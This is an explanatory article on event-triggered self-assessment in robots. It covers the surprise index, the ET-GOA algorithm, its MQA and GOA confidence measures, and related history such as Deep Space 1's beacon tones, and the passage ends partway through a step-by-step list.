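# Event-triggered self-assessment in robots: when a machine should check its own state and ask for help

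## What it means for a robot to assess itself on a trigger

Event-triggered self-assessment keeps a robot's estimate of its own abilities up to date while it works. Before a task, a robot can predict how well it will do, often by simulating the task. That prediction takes time to compute and becomes outdated. An event-triggered robot therefore runs a quick check throughout the task, comparing what it observes with what it expected, and repeats the slow prediction only when the two don't match. Based on the new estimate, a person may step in or the robot may ask for help. Deciding when to turn to a human is a similar problem for software agents.

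Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describe a typical case in which a search and rescue team sends a robot to look for survivors after a disaster while a person monitors it from a safe distance. Suppose the robot simulates its route ten times before it leaves, arrives in time in nine of the simulations, and reports high confidence. A few minutes later, debris blocks the corridor ahead. The robot's estimate is still nine in ten because nothing has recomputed it, but that estimate depended on a model of the building in which the corridor was open.

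The person watching must decide from video and telemetry whether to let the robot drive. Someone who relies on the old estimate may push the robot past its limits. Conlon and colleagues add that an unexpected failure can lower the person's trust, so that they use the robot less even where it would do well. A stale estimate can also be too low. If the way ahead turns out clearer than the robot's map showed, the person may keep steering by hand unnecessarily.

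### The terms

Competence is a robot's ability to reach stated outcomes in given conditions, and self-assessment is the robot's own estimate of how well it can do, is doing or has done a task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts and must avoid a motorcycle gang that steals them. One sample statement of competence is that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, with the roadside sensors between 0 and 30 °C. The statement does not cover hotter days. Competence also depends on the standard someone sets, so a truck that needs fifty minutes is competent if the limit is an hour but not if it is forty-five minutes.

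To predict outcomes, the robot needs a world model, which is a simulator or learned model of itself and its surroundings. This is separate from its robot policy, the program or trained network that chooses its actions, and either can fail while the other works. For example, the truck may steer well even though its world model is missing a road closure.

The supervisor is the person who watches over one or more robots and can take control or give guidance. A robot's level of autonomy is how much it does without the supervisor, ranging from manual remote control to fully independent operation. Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, trace many later autonomy scales to a ten-point scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At level six of that scale, the machine acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Parasuraman and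 colleagues later allowed a different level for each stage of the work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. For example, a rescue robot could map a building alone but leave the choice of route to its supervisor.

### Before, during and after a task

Researchers sort self-assessment by when it happens. *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, uses the Latin labels common in the field: *a priori* (before the task), *in situ* (during it) and *post hoc* (after it). The doughnut truck's dispatcher might want an assessment before the run to decide whether to send the truck, another during the run on hearing that a road has closed, and one afterwards to decide whether the truck needs better software or hardware.

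*A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) describes how a robot can assess itself before a task. The robot keeps a record of how often each of its actions has succeeded from given starting conditions, and how long the action took. To assess a new task, it steps through the actions in simulation, draws a result and a duration for each from the record, and ends the run if an action fails. From many such runs, it estimates the chance of success, the action most likely to fail and the finishing time. Small risks add up, so a task of ten actions that each succeed 95% of the time, independently, succeeds only about 60% of the time.

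Frasca and Scheutz acknowledge that the simulation cannot account for errors caused by features of the environment that the robot does not model. More runs make the estimate more precise for the modelled world, but they do not fix this problem. The rescue robot could simulate the open corridor ten thousand times without learning about the debris, which it has to detect with its sensors during the task.

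### Noticing, judging and asking

Three decisions come between the falling debris and a person taking the controls, and people often treat them as one. The robot has to detect that something has changed and assess whether the task is still feasible. Somebody then has to decide whether a person should get involved.

Conlon and colleagues demonstrated the whole sequence with a small wheeled robot. They put a cardboard box in its path, and the robot stopped because it could not steer around obstacles. It detected the box with its camera and added a copy to the world model. The earlier simulation had predicted steady movement, so the robot's actual position fell further behind the predicted one. The robot simulated the rest of the task again only after this mismatch crossed a threshold. The new simulation included the box, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor took over,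 drove it around the box and handed control back. The robot then assessed itself again, reported "very good confidence", and finished the route alone.

In this demonstration the robot never requested help. It reported a low estimate, and the supervisor alone decided whether to intervene. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what each report meant. So the ten runs show that the parts work together on a real robot, but they are weak evidence about what an ordinary operator would do with the same reports.

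Each decision can also occur alone:

- **Noticing without judging or asking.** Some monitors track a robot's "vitals" and register that the machine is degrading. As Conlon and colleagues point out, such a monitor gives a snapshot of the robot's condition and no prediction of whether the task will suffer.
- **Judging without noticing or asking.** The interface in the box demonstration had a button with which the supervisor could order a fresh assessment at any moment. Nothing needs to have changed, and the answer may be that all is well.
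- **Asking without noticing or judging.** Roehr and Shi describe a scheme by Kaupp and Makarenko in which the robot consults its operator whenever the operator's information looks useful enough for the next decision. The task may be perfectly feasible and the world exactly as expected.

Roehr and Shi's proposal merges two of the steps, estimating success and deciding whether to change who is in control. The robot has a confidence κ that it will succeed, and the operator has a trust τ in the robot, both between 0 and 1. Trust is based on how often the robot has succeeded at that level of autonomy, combined with a prior guess while experience is limited. The robot may act autonomously only while κ > 1 − τ. With trust at 0.7, it loses that permission once its confidence falls to 0.3. The rule is simple and lets a robot with a good record act autonomously at lower confidence, but it takes no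 account of whether a person could do any better. If the debris has sealed the corridor completely, the robot's confidence is rightly near zero, but a human driver will not get through either.

Keeping the decisions apart also makes failures easier to trace. A robot that drives on into rubble may have failed to detect it, detected it but judged it passable, or judged it impassable but sent no message, and each fault needs a different repair.

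### What constant, periodic and event-triggered assessment cost

Constantly recomputing a robot's estimates to keep them from going stale takes a lot of computation. In the simulation experiments by Conlon and colleagues, one full assessment required ten runs of a detailed physics simulator and took 46.17 seconds on average. Comparing observation with prediction took 0.003 seconds, which is roughly fifteen thousand times faster.

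Those timings allow a rough comparison for a one-hour mission in which two events affect the outcome, assuming every assessment takes the average time.

| Schedule | Computing time over the hour | Wait between a change and the start of a reassessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant: full assessment every second | about 46 hours | up to 1 second, if the computing power existed |
| Periodic: full assessment every 5 minutes | about 9 minutes | 2.5 minutes on average, 5 at most |
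| Event-triggered: quick check every second, full assessment after each of the two changes | under 2 minutes | about a second if the check registers the change at once; no upper limit if it does not |

This robot cannot assess itself constantly. The closest it could come is to run assessments back to back, which would occupy the computer for the whole hour. Periodic assessment is feasible, but the designer has to choose the interval. A shorter interval means more assessments that find nothing new, while a longer one leaves the supervisor with an outdated figure for longer.

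Event-triggered assessment looks best on both counts, though the robot still monitors itself between events. A quick check runs every second of the mission, which in the example means 3,600 checks and about eleven seconds of computing in total. Only the more computationally demanding assessment is reserved for events. The designer chooses what counts as an event. Conlon and colleagues use a surprise index, which is lower the less probable an observation is under the robot's own prediction. Their algorithm, ET-GOA, starts a new assessment when the index drops too low.

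The advantage depends entirely on how accurate the quick check is. Ten false alarms in the hour would raise the number of full assessments to twelve, the same as on the five-minute schedule, and eliminate the saving. A missed change is worse, because a purely event-triggered robot may keep the stale estimate until the end of the mission. Periodic assessment starts afresh within five minutes regardless of the quick check's result, and catches the change if the updated world model contains it. Adding an infrequent periodic assessment in the background would limit the risk with a modest amount of extra computation.

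### Where the idea came from

The trigger comes from control engineering. A digital controller traditionally measures and corrects a system at fixed intervals. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Bernhardsson and Åström (1999) studied correcting the system only when it has strayed too far, which they call "control by exception". Early accelerometers and satellite thrusters already worked this way, but the mathematics is harder than for fixed intervals, and the subject had received little attention since about 1980.

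Their simplest example is a single quantity that drifts at random and should stay near zero. The event-based controller resets the quantity to zero whenever it reaches a limit *d* in either direction. The variance of this kind of drift grows by one unit per unit of time, so a reset comes on average every *d*² units, and the variance of the error is *d*²/6. A controller that corrects at fixed intervals of length *h* achieves, at best, a variance of (3 + √3)*h*/6. With equal average rates, *h* = *d*², the periodic controller has 3 + √3, or about 4.7, times the variance, so it must sample 4.7 times as fast to do equally well. Part of that gap comes from the event-based controller's stronger, instantaneous corrections. When both controllers may use them, the factor is 3, so most of the gain comes from the timing.

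Bernhardsson and Åström also considered a more realistic version, which measures at a fast fixed rate but acts only when the quantity leaves its limits. It performs almost as well as the ideal one, as long as it measures much more often than it corrects. The robot's quick check and more demanding assessment are arranged in the same way. But the figure of 4.7 does not apply to the robot, because their controller directly measures the quantity it is meant to keep small. The robot uses surprising observations as a proxy for lost competence, and an observation can be surprising without mattering to the task.

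In 2007 Paulo Tabuada gave a more general treatment of event-triggered control. In his scheme, the controller recomputes its action when the gap between the last measured state and the present one exceeds a set fraction of the present state's size. He proved that, under suitable conditions, the system remains stable and there is always a minimum time between events. This minimum matters in practice because a trigger that could fire without pause would not save any computation.

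The idea of a robot that asks its operator for help has a separate history. In *Collaborative Control* (1999), Terrence Fong, who worked on remotely driven vehicles, proposed that the robot should make requests of the human and that the system should treat the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like any other noisy component. Fong's 2001 thesis, also titled *Collaborative Control*, turned this idea into a working system built around dialogue and tested it in several driving applications and a user study. In *Robot, Asker of Questions* (2003), Fong reported that a user study found that the dialogue helped people understand the problems the robot had run into, and that human assistance is a limited resource that needs careful management.

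NASA combined self-assessment with a request for contact on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Engineers on the ground normally spent much of their time reading telemetry from spacecraft that were working properly. *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* (Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues) describes an experiment in which the probe would assess its own health and send one of four radio tones. "Nominal" meant that nobody needed to download engineering data. "Interesting" asked for contact when convenient, for instance after a device had reset itself. "Important" meant that the spacecraft could deteriorate or lose data unless contact was made within a certain time, for instance because its memory was nearly full. "Urgent" meant a critical failure from which the spacecraft could not recover alone.

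A lookup table linked events to tones, and the engineers could change it during the mission. An unexplained reset might be urgent in the first weeks but merely interesting a few months later, once people understood it. The spacecraft would detect the same event both times but send a different tone to show how urgently it needed help. NASA JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* reports that the onboard data summaries and the sending and detection of tones agreed well with preflight predictions. That result supports the signalling but does not measure how much work the tones saved on the ground.

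Events determined which tone Deep Space 1 sent, but the probe transmitted on a schedule, for 30 to 60 minutes a day, because its ion engine needed the power. A regular "nominal" tone also confirmed that the probe could still transmit. Planners of the SIRTF space telescope considered a cheaper variant, a single tone sent only in case of trouble. Listening for it every two hours would have cut the response time to a fault from twelve hours to two at most. But Sherwood and colleagues warned that if the ground station heard nothing, the telescope might be fine or might be too badly damaged to transmit. A robot that contacts its supervisor only on a trigger leaves the same doubt. For Deep Space 1, Sherwood and colleagues advised operators to interpret a missing tone by the time since the last one, and to assume a problem after some number of silent days.

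## Measuring how surprising an observation is

The quick check needs a number for how badly an observation fits the robot's prediction. This number must account for both the size of the error and how widely the robot's simulated runs spread. A half-metre error in position is large on a smooth floor, where simulated runs end within centimetres of each other, but normal on loose gravel, where they scatter by a metre.

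The bare probability of an observation has a different fault. It depends on how many outcomes are possible, as *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) illustrates with a fair coin. The chance of all heads is 1 in 32 in a model of five tosses and about one in a million in a model of twenty, though both models describe the coin correctly.

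The surprise index, which Habbema proposed in 1976 in work on medical diagnosis, compares the observation with everything else that could have happened. It adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that the model rates as less likely than the observed one:

SI(*e*) = the sum of P(*e*′) over all outcomes *e*′ with P(*e*′) < P(*e*)

The index lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean more surprise. Suppose a robot predicts that it will reach a doorway on time with probability 0.70, late with probability 0.25 and never with probability 0.05. If it arrives late, the index is 0.05, because never arriving was the only less likely outcome.

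The strict "less than" can give an unsurprising observation an index of 0, the value for maximum surprise. As Zagorecki and colleagues note, every sequence of fair coin tosses scores 0, because no sequence is less likely than any other. A robot that is certain it will see three craters, and then sees three, also scores 0. Using ≤ instead of < includes ties and changes these zeros to ones. The choice makes no difference for a Gaussian prediction of a position, but a designer who monitors counts should include ties.

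### Other measures of surprise

In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collected 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and found no consensus. Some measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, as the surprise index does. Others measure the probability that the environment has changed. A robot deciding whether to reassess itself would ideally use that probability, but calculating it requires a model of how often changes happen and what follows them. Few robots have such a model for falling debris.

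The term "surprise index" refers to more than one measure. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) describes an older one by Warren Weaver, which divides the average probability of an outcome, Σ*p*², by the probability of the outcome that occurred. Weaver's index rises with surprise and can exceed 1.

**Entropy-based surprise.** Information theory scores an observation as −log *p*, often called Shannon surprise. The average score over all outcomes is the entropy. All heads scores 5 bits in the five-toss model and 20 bits in the twenty-toss model. The score has no upper bound, so no single threshold suits both models. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dartboard on which every point is equally likely. Every throw gets a high score, although someone who understands the board learns nothing from it. With ties included, the surprise index is 1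 for every throw.

Bayesian surprise, a related measure, is the relative entropy between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. It has no upper bound either, and Wang and colleagues point out that it becomes "stubborn", because each new observation changes a well-informed observer's beliefs less. After a thousand uneventful hours, a robot that learned this way might barely change its beliefs when it found one blocked corridor. The surprise index is calculated from the prediction for the present run, so it does not shrink as the robot gains experience unless the predictions become vaguer.

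A p-value is the probability, if a model is correct, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The analyst has to decide what counts as extreme. For discrete data, Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-values for model checking*, describe a natural choice, which is to count every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one. The resulting p-value is the surprise index with ties included. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, distinguish the two by their use, since the index has a meaning without any hypothesis test. This distinction is fair when the index is only displayed. But a robot that reassesses itself whenever the index drops below 0.05 is in effect running a test at the 5% level, and will get some false alarms even with a perfect model.

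Evans and Jang point out that p-values for continuous data can depend on the units, and the index also has this weakness. Suppose a robot predicts that its speed will be between 1 and 2 m/s, with all speeds equally likely. A speed of 1.05 m/s is then unremarkable, and with ties included its index is 1. If the designer instead monitors the time taken to cover one metre, which is the inverse of speed, the same prediction makes long times less likely than short ones, and the same observation has an index of 0.05. Evans and Jang's remedy is to account for the finite precision of every real measurement and correct for the way the conversion stretches the scale. For a robot, the simplest safeguard is to calculate the index in the units that the sensor measures.

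**Consistency tests for Kalman filters.** A Kalman filter tracks something by predicting the next measurement, comparing it with the actual one and correcting its estimate. Engineers test whether the filter's stated uncertainty matches its errors. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, set out the two usual statistics:

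- The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) scales the error in the estimated state by the stated uncertainty. It requires the true state, so engineers can calculate it only in simulation or with an external tracking system.
- The normalized innovation squared (NIS) does the same for the gap between predicted and actual measurements, which the robot always has.

If the filter is well tuned, the average NIS equals the number of measured quantities. A higher average means that the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means that it overstates its uncertainty. The surprise index warns only of overconfidence, because a trigger fires on low values and errors smaller than predicted raise the index. A correct NIS average doesn't prove that the filter is well tuned. Chen and colleagues found a filter with badly wrong noise settings whose average was still 2, the correct value for its two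 measured quantities.

### Computing the index

Adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one means going through every possible outcome. Thirty on-off sensors have more than a billion possible joint readings, and each extra sensor doubles the number. The calculation also requires the probability of every joint reading, which many models cannot provide directly.

Zagorecki and colleagues propose an approximate way to measure how surprising a case is under a Bayesian network, which calculates a joint probability by multiplying many conditional probabilities. The logarithm of such a product is a sum of many terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. Their method draws random cases from the model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their log probabilities, and finds where the observed case's log probability falls on the corresponding curve. They report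 no measurements of the error this introduces.

For Gaussian predictions, Ratheesh and colleagues derived an exact formula. A Gaussian prediction of *n* values has a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the spread of each value and the correlations between them. The probability density at an observation *y* depends only on the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*ε* = (*y* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*)

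For a single value, *ε* is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For several values, it also accounts for their correlations. The density is proportional to exp(−*ε*/2), so an outcome is less likely than the observed one exactly when its *ε* is larger. In two dimensions, outcomes of equal density form ellipses around the mean, and the surprise index is the probability of landing outside the ellipse that passes through the observation.

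Rescaling by Σ turns the deviations into *n* independent standard normal variables, and *ε* is the sum of their squares. Such a sum follows the chi-square distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, so the index is the upper tail of that distribution:

SI(*y*) = P(χ²ₙ > *ε*)

The index is 1 when the observation equals the mean and approaches 0 as the observation moves away from it. For an observation with one value, the index is the two-tailed probability of a normal distribution. For an observation with two values, it is exp(−*ε*/2).

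NIS has the same mathematical form. Ratheesh and colleagues stress that their index needs no filtering, since it compares the whole sequence of measurements with what the model predicted at the start. But for a linear system with Gaussian noise, the NIS values of a run add up to the same *ε*, so the two methods differ mainly in procedure.

The formula agreed well with a brute-force grid calculation in a test where a GPS-like sensor took repeated noisy readings of a stationary platform's position in two dimensions. The readings are correlated because they all depend on the same unknown position, so Σ has to cover the whole sequence.

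The researchers' main example is a simulated spacecraft that has to stay near a halo orbit in the Sun–Earth system. In one test, the spacecraft followed its reference path exactly, and they ran 100 simulations at each of five true sensor noise variances, ranging from half to twice the assumed value. When the assumed noise was correct, the index averaged 0.5, because a correct model makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The index fell to 0 when the sensor was noisier than assumed and quickly rose to 1 when it was less noisy.

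These shifts are so clear because the index covered all measurements since the start. Suppose that sensor noise is the only source of uncertainty and its variance is 1.5 times the assumed value. A typical single measurement of six values then has an index of about 0.17, which is unremarkable, but ten such measurements taken together have an index of about 0.007. However, the covariance matrix grows with every measurement, so Ratheesh and colleagues used only 100 measurements per trajectory in the next test to keep the calculation manageable.

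In that test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) steered the spacecraft, making 15 corrections per orbit. The researchers started the spacecraft from positions drawn with the same uncertainty as in training, then with three and five times as much. The average index stayed near 0.5 while the trajectories followed the orbit, and it dropped as they diverged. This happened earlier when the starting positions were more scattered. In one run, the index was above 0.8 for most of the orbit and fell sharply when the spacecraft drifted away at the end.

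### From the index to a trigger

Model Quality Assessment (MQA), the quick check in ET-GOA, applies the surprise index separately to each quantity on a list *I* that the designer draws up, and keeps the smallest result:

MQAₜ = the minimum over *i* in *I* of SI(*s*ₜ,ᵢ , *π*ₜ,ᵢ)

Here *s*ₜ,ᵢ is the observed value of quantity *i* at time *t*, and *π*ₜ,ᵢ is the world model's prediction for it. A new assessment starts when MQA falls below a threshold *δ*. The experiments in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* used the robot's three position coordinates as the quantities. Each prediction was a normal distribution whose mean and spread came from the simulated runs.

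Taking the smallest of several indices gives different results from calculating one index for all the quantities together. The table shows two cases with two independent coordinates and a threshold of 0.05.

| Deviation in *x* and *y* (standard deviations) | Index for *x* | Index for *y* | MQA | Joint index | Which test fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 0 | 0.046 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.135 | MQA only |
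| 1.8 and 1.8 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.039 | Joint test only |

MQA accepts any observation within a square that extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction, while the joint test accepts any within a circle of radius 2.45 standard deviations. MQA rejects an observation just beyond the middle of one side of the square, but the joint test accepts it because it is still inside the circle. An observation near a corner can be inside the square but outside the circle, so that only the joint test rejects it. MQA is therefore better at detecting a fault that strongly affects one quantity, and the joint test is better at detecting one that moderately affects several.

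The difference can be much larger when the quantities are correlated. Suppose the robot is driving diagonally along a corridor and its speed is less certain than its direction, so that its errors in *x* and *y* have a correlation of, say, 0.9. If the robot is 1.5 standard deviations ahead of its expected position in *x* and 1.5 behind in *y*, each coordinate has an index of 0.13 and MQA raises no alarm. But the robot is nearly seven standard deviations to the side of its line, and the joint index is less than one in a billion. Still, MQA shows which quantity caused an alarm and doesn't require an estimate of the correlations, which would be unreliable with only ten simulated runs.

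### When surprise and competence come apart

The spacecraft's task was to stay near the reference orbit, so a surprising position was already a poor result. For most robots, surprise is less closely tied to poor performance. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* presents MQA as an indication of when competence may have changed, but not how. That indication can also be wrong in several ways.

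A surprising observation does not always matter. For example, a rescue robot skids on a wet patch and falls two metres behind its predicted position, with twenty minutes to spare. MQA drops, and the robot spends most of a minute running new simulations, which leave its confidence unchanged. The trigger worked as designed and used only computing time, though it may also have distracted the supervisor.

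A faulty sensor can produce the same low index. The system in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) responds to surprise by discarding unreliable sensor readings so that a simulated car can keep driving with the remaining ones, whereas ET-GOA discards the old forecast. A robot cannot tell from the index alone which response is right. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) mentions detectors that look only for changes relevant to the robot's task, which should avoid some pointless alarms if the designer can specify what is relevant.

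Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested an early version of ET-GOA on a simulated delivery robot in a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could damage the robot, and dust zones disturbed its movement. The trigger monitored how many of each were in view, with a threshold of 0.05. In some runs obstacles appeared at step 10 and vanished at step 30, and in others the order was reversed. Over 100 runs of each kind, the robot's reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

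The robot needed the new simulations to tell whether conditions were better or worse than predicted. The trigger couldn't distinguish the two, because finding far fewer craters than predicted can be just as improbable as finding far more. Wang and colleagues criticize surprise measures in general as "one-sided" because they have a single threshold, whereas people distinguish good surprises from bad ones. A robot that skipped the reassessment and asked for help whenever MQA dropped would sometimes call its supervisor when conditions had improved, for example because the road had cleared.

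Encountering a hazard is not surprising if the world model includes it. In the ET-GOA simulations, MQA stayed high when the robot entered a zone that halved its speed, as long as the world model contained the zone. This is how the check should work, because the assessment made before the task had already allowed for the delay.

The trigger can miss a failure that the robot predicted as a risk. Suppose the robot has to cross rubble and gets stuck in three of its ten simulated runs, so it sets out with a 70% chance of success. If it then gets stuck, the index for "stuck", with ties included, is 0.3, far above the 0.05 threshold. A normal curve fitted to the simulated positions, seven at one point and three at another, gives about 0.13, which is also above the threshold. Waiting does not help, because as the successful simulated runs move ahead, the fitted curve widens as fast as the robot's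 deviation grows. The trigger therefore does not fire, even though the chance of success has fallen from 70% to almost nothing.

One solution is to detect known failures separately. The gauge-reading robot in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses a classifier trained on labelled examples of known failures, such as systematic misreadings. It detects unknown failures by checking whether the world model's prediction errors exceed a threshold.

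**A vague world model.** If a world model predicts that the robot could be almost anywhere in the building, hardly any observation will seem surprising. In the spacecraft example, too wide a noise estimate caused a mild form of this problem by pushing the index to 1. The ET-GOA simulation experiments deliberately added some vagueness by setting a minimum predicted spread of 1 m. Without it, ten nearly identical simulated runs would give a spread close to zero, and the smallest deviation would set off the trigger. With a spread of 1 m and a threshold of 0.1, the trigger fires only when the robot is more than 1.6 m from its predicted position, in an arena measuring 4 by 10 m.

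Two recent detectors treat the world model's uncertainty in opposite ways. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the uncertainty as the alarm score for a two-armed robot. The developers trained the world model only on successful runs and found that high uncertainty reliably distinguished failures from normal operation. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) monitor a robotic crane. They divide each prediction error by the predicted spread, so greater uncertainty makes an alarm less likely. They then compare the scaled errors with those from normal runs of the same crane. If the model always predicts too wide a spread, its scaled errors are normally small, and a sudden increase stands out even if the errors remain well within that spread.

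ET-GOA can miss a change that doesn't affect any variable on its list. If the delivery robot's cargo falls off but its movement stays the same, its *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates will match the prediction all the way to the goal. They will also match if the supervisor moves the deadline forward, even though the robot may no longer be competent by the new standard. A longer list would catch more changes but also cause more false alarms. The ET-GOA experiments did not vary the list.

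Beddow and colleagues added a second signal to the prediction errors. Their monitor also estimates the crane's own dynamics, such as the strength of its motors, and either signal can trigger an alarm. The prediction errors are meant to reveal outside disturbances such as a collision, and the estimated dynamics to reveal wear. Over 240 runs of a real crane, observed only through cameras, the method classified anomalies 26% better than the strongest alternative and identified the failing motor with 88% accuracy. The designer still has to choose which properties of the crane to estimate, and the monitor would miss a fault that affects neither those properties nor the crane's movement.

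## An algorithm that reassesses only after a surprise

A low MQA means only that the robot's forecast no longer fits its observations. When MQA is low, ET-GOA runs GOA, the slower calculation that estimates how the task will turn out from that point. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tested ET-GOA in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*. MQA and GOA both belong to the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework, which splits a robot's confidence into parts that can fail separately.

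### Five sources of confidence

The idea of machine self-confidence comes from Hutchins and colleagues, whose version needed a person to set the ratings for each new kind of situation. Israelsen and colleagues wanted the robot to calculate its own ratings from numbers that its planning software already produces. They start from the steps that most autonomous systems go through: the robot interprets an order, predicts what its actions will do, searches for a plan and carries it out. Five factors rate different parts of this process:

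- Interpretation of Task Assessment rates how well the robot has translated the user's wishes into a goal.
- Model Quality Assessment (MQA) rates how well the world model's predictions match what the robot observes.
- Solver Quality Assessment rates the robot's plan against one from an optimal or trusted planner.
- Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) rates how far the plan is likely to achieve the outcomes that the user asked for.
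- Past Experience Assessment rates the robot's record on the same task or similar ones.

Separate ratings help locate a problem. For their doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues computed the best possible driving policy on one road network and simulated 10,000 deliveries. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, so the outcome rating was low even though no planner could have done better. A dispatcher who saw a low outcome rating beside a high solver rating would know that better planning software would not help. The factors also interact, since a more detailed world model is better but gives the planner more possibilities to search. With the same computing time, the planner may find a worse plan.

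Before the 2024 paper, only GOA and Solver Quality Assessment had complete, validated versions. The paper added one for MQA. ET-GOA uses only two of the five factors, so by design it misses some problems. For example, if the robot misinterprets its order and drives smoothly to the wrong room, its observations match the forecast all the way and both ratings stay high.

### How GOA turns simulated runs into a confidence

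GOA measures confidence by comparing the whole spread of simulated outcomes with a target that the user sets. Many planners maximise a reward, so the simplest measure would be the average reward that the planner expects, but Israelsen and colleagues give two main reasons against it. An average hides the spread of outcomes, so a plan that always finishes just in time can score the same as one that finishes either very early or very late. The reward numbers are also partly arbitrary, because a designer can rescale them without changing the robot's behaviour.

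The method of comparison comes from finance, where analysts use it to weigh an investment's possible gains and losses around a minimum acceptable return. The robot simulates the task several times and ranks the outcomes, so that a larger value *z* means a better outcome and *z*\* is the worst acceptable one. It then calculates two sums, the upper and lower partial moments:

UPM = the sum of (*z* − *z*\* + 1) × P(*z*) over all outcomes with *z* ≥ *z*\*

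LPM = the sum of (*z*\* − *z*) × P(*z*) over all outcomes with *z* < *z*\*

P(*z*) is the share of simulated runs that ended with outcome *z*. The extra 1 gives some credit to runs that only just meet the target. GOA is the upper moment as a fraction of the two together:

GOA = UPM / (UPM + LPM)

The formula printed in the 2024 paper has a different last step, which puts the ratio UPM/LPM directly into the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). Because the ratio is never negative, this formula cannot give a value below 0.5. The robot reported values close to 0, so the experiments must have used a different formula. Israelsen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio first. With their standard curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this gives exactly the fraction above.

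Suppose the target is to finish within 60 seconds, and *z* is the number of seconds to spare, so *z*\* is 0. Eight of ten simulated runs take 55 seconds and two take 65. Each 55-second run has 5 seconds to spare, plus the extra 1, so UPM is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Each 65-second run is 5 seconds late, so LPM is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. GOA is 4.8/(4.8 + 1.0), or 0.83. The table compares this case with three others.

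| Ten simulated finishing times | Runs on time | UPM | LPM | GOA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight at 55 s, two at 65 s | 8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Eight at 55 s, two at 95 s | 8 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| Ten at 59 s | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three at 30 s, seven at 62 s | 3 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 0.87 |

GOA differs from the probability of success because it also depends on how early or late the runs are. The first two cases have the same number of punctual runs, but GOA halves when the late ones are very late. In the last case the robot usually misses the deadline, yet GOA is higher than in the first because the three punctual runs are half a minute early and the others are only two seconds late. This is reasonable for a supervisor who cares about the size of the delay, but misleading for one who has to get a robot through a fire door before it closes.

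Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different sets of outcomes can produce the same score. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they recommend a version that ignores the margins. GOA also ignores the margins if the designer sorts outcomes into two classes, "on time" and "late". The first case then scores 0.8 and the last 0.3, the shares of runs that are on time. Israelsen and colleagues also considered cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge risks, in which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. They preferred the simpler ratio because the theory's curves are hard to determine for each user.

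A run in which the robot never arrives has no finishing time, so the designer has to assign one, and that choice can determine the result. If nine runs take 55 seconds and the tenth gets stuck, GOA is 0.47 when the stuck run counts as 120 seconds and 0.09 when it counts as 600.

The number of simulated runs also matters. If the robot has a 10% chance of being late, about 35% of ten-run ET-GOA assessments will include no late arrival and give a GOA of exactly 1. The group's earlier study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), used 100 runs per task, which would almost never miss a risk of that size. But those assessments took place before the task, when a long calculation does less harm.

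The robot can translate GOA into words for a human reader. In the 2024 paper, "very bad confidence" means a value below 0.25, "bad" runs up to 0.4, "fair" up to 0.6 and "good" up to 0.75, with "very good" above that. The 2022 study used the same five labels with different limits, and its "very good" began at 0.875 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A robot with a GOA of 0.83 would have "very good confidence" on the later scale but "good" on the earlier one, so a supervisor who switched between the two systems would have to relearn what the labels mean.

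### The loop, step by step

ET-GOA links the two measures as follows:

1. The designer supplies a world model, a task, a target for each outcome of interest, a threshold *δ* and the list of quantities to monitor.
2. The robot simulates the whole task several times from its starting state. It stores the predicted values for every time step in a buffer.
3. From the same simulated runs, the robot calculates GOA, reports it to the supervisor and sets off.
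4. At each time step, the robot takes a new observation, looks up the stored prediction for that moment and calculates MQA.
5. If MQA has not fallen below *δ*, the robot carries on and its last reported confidence stands.
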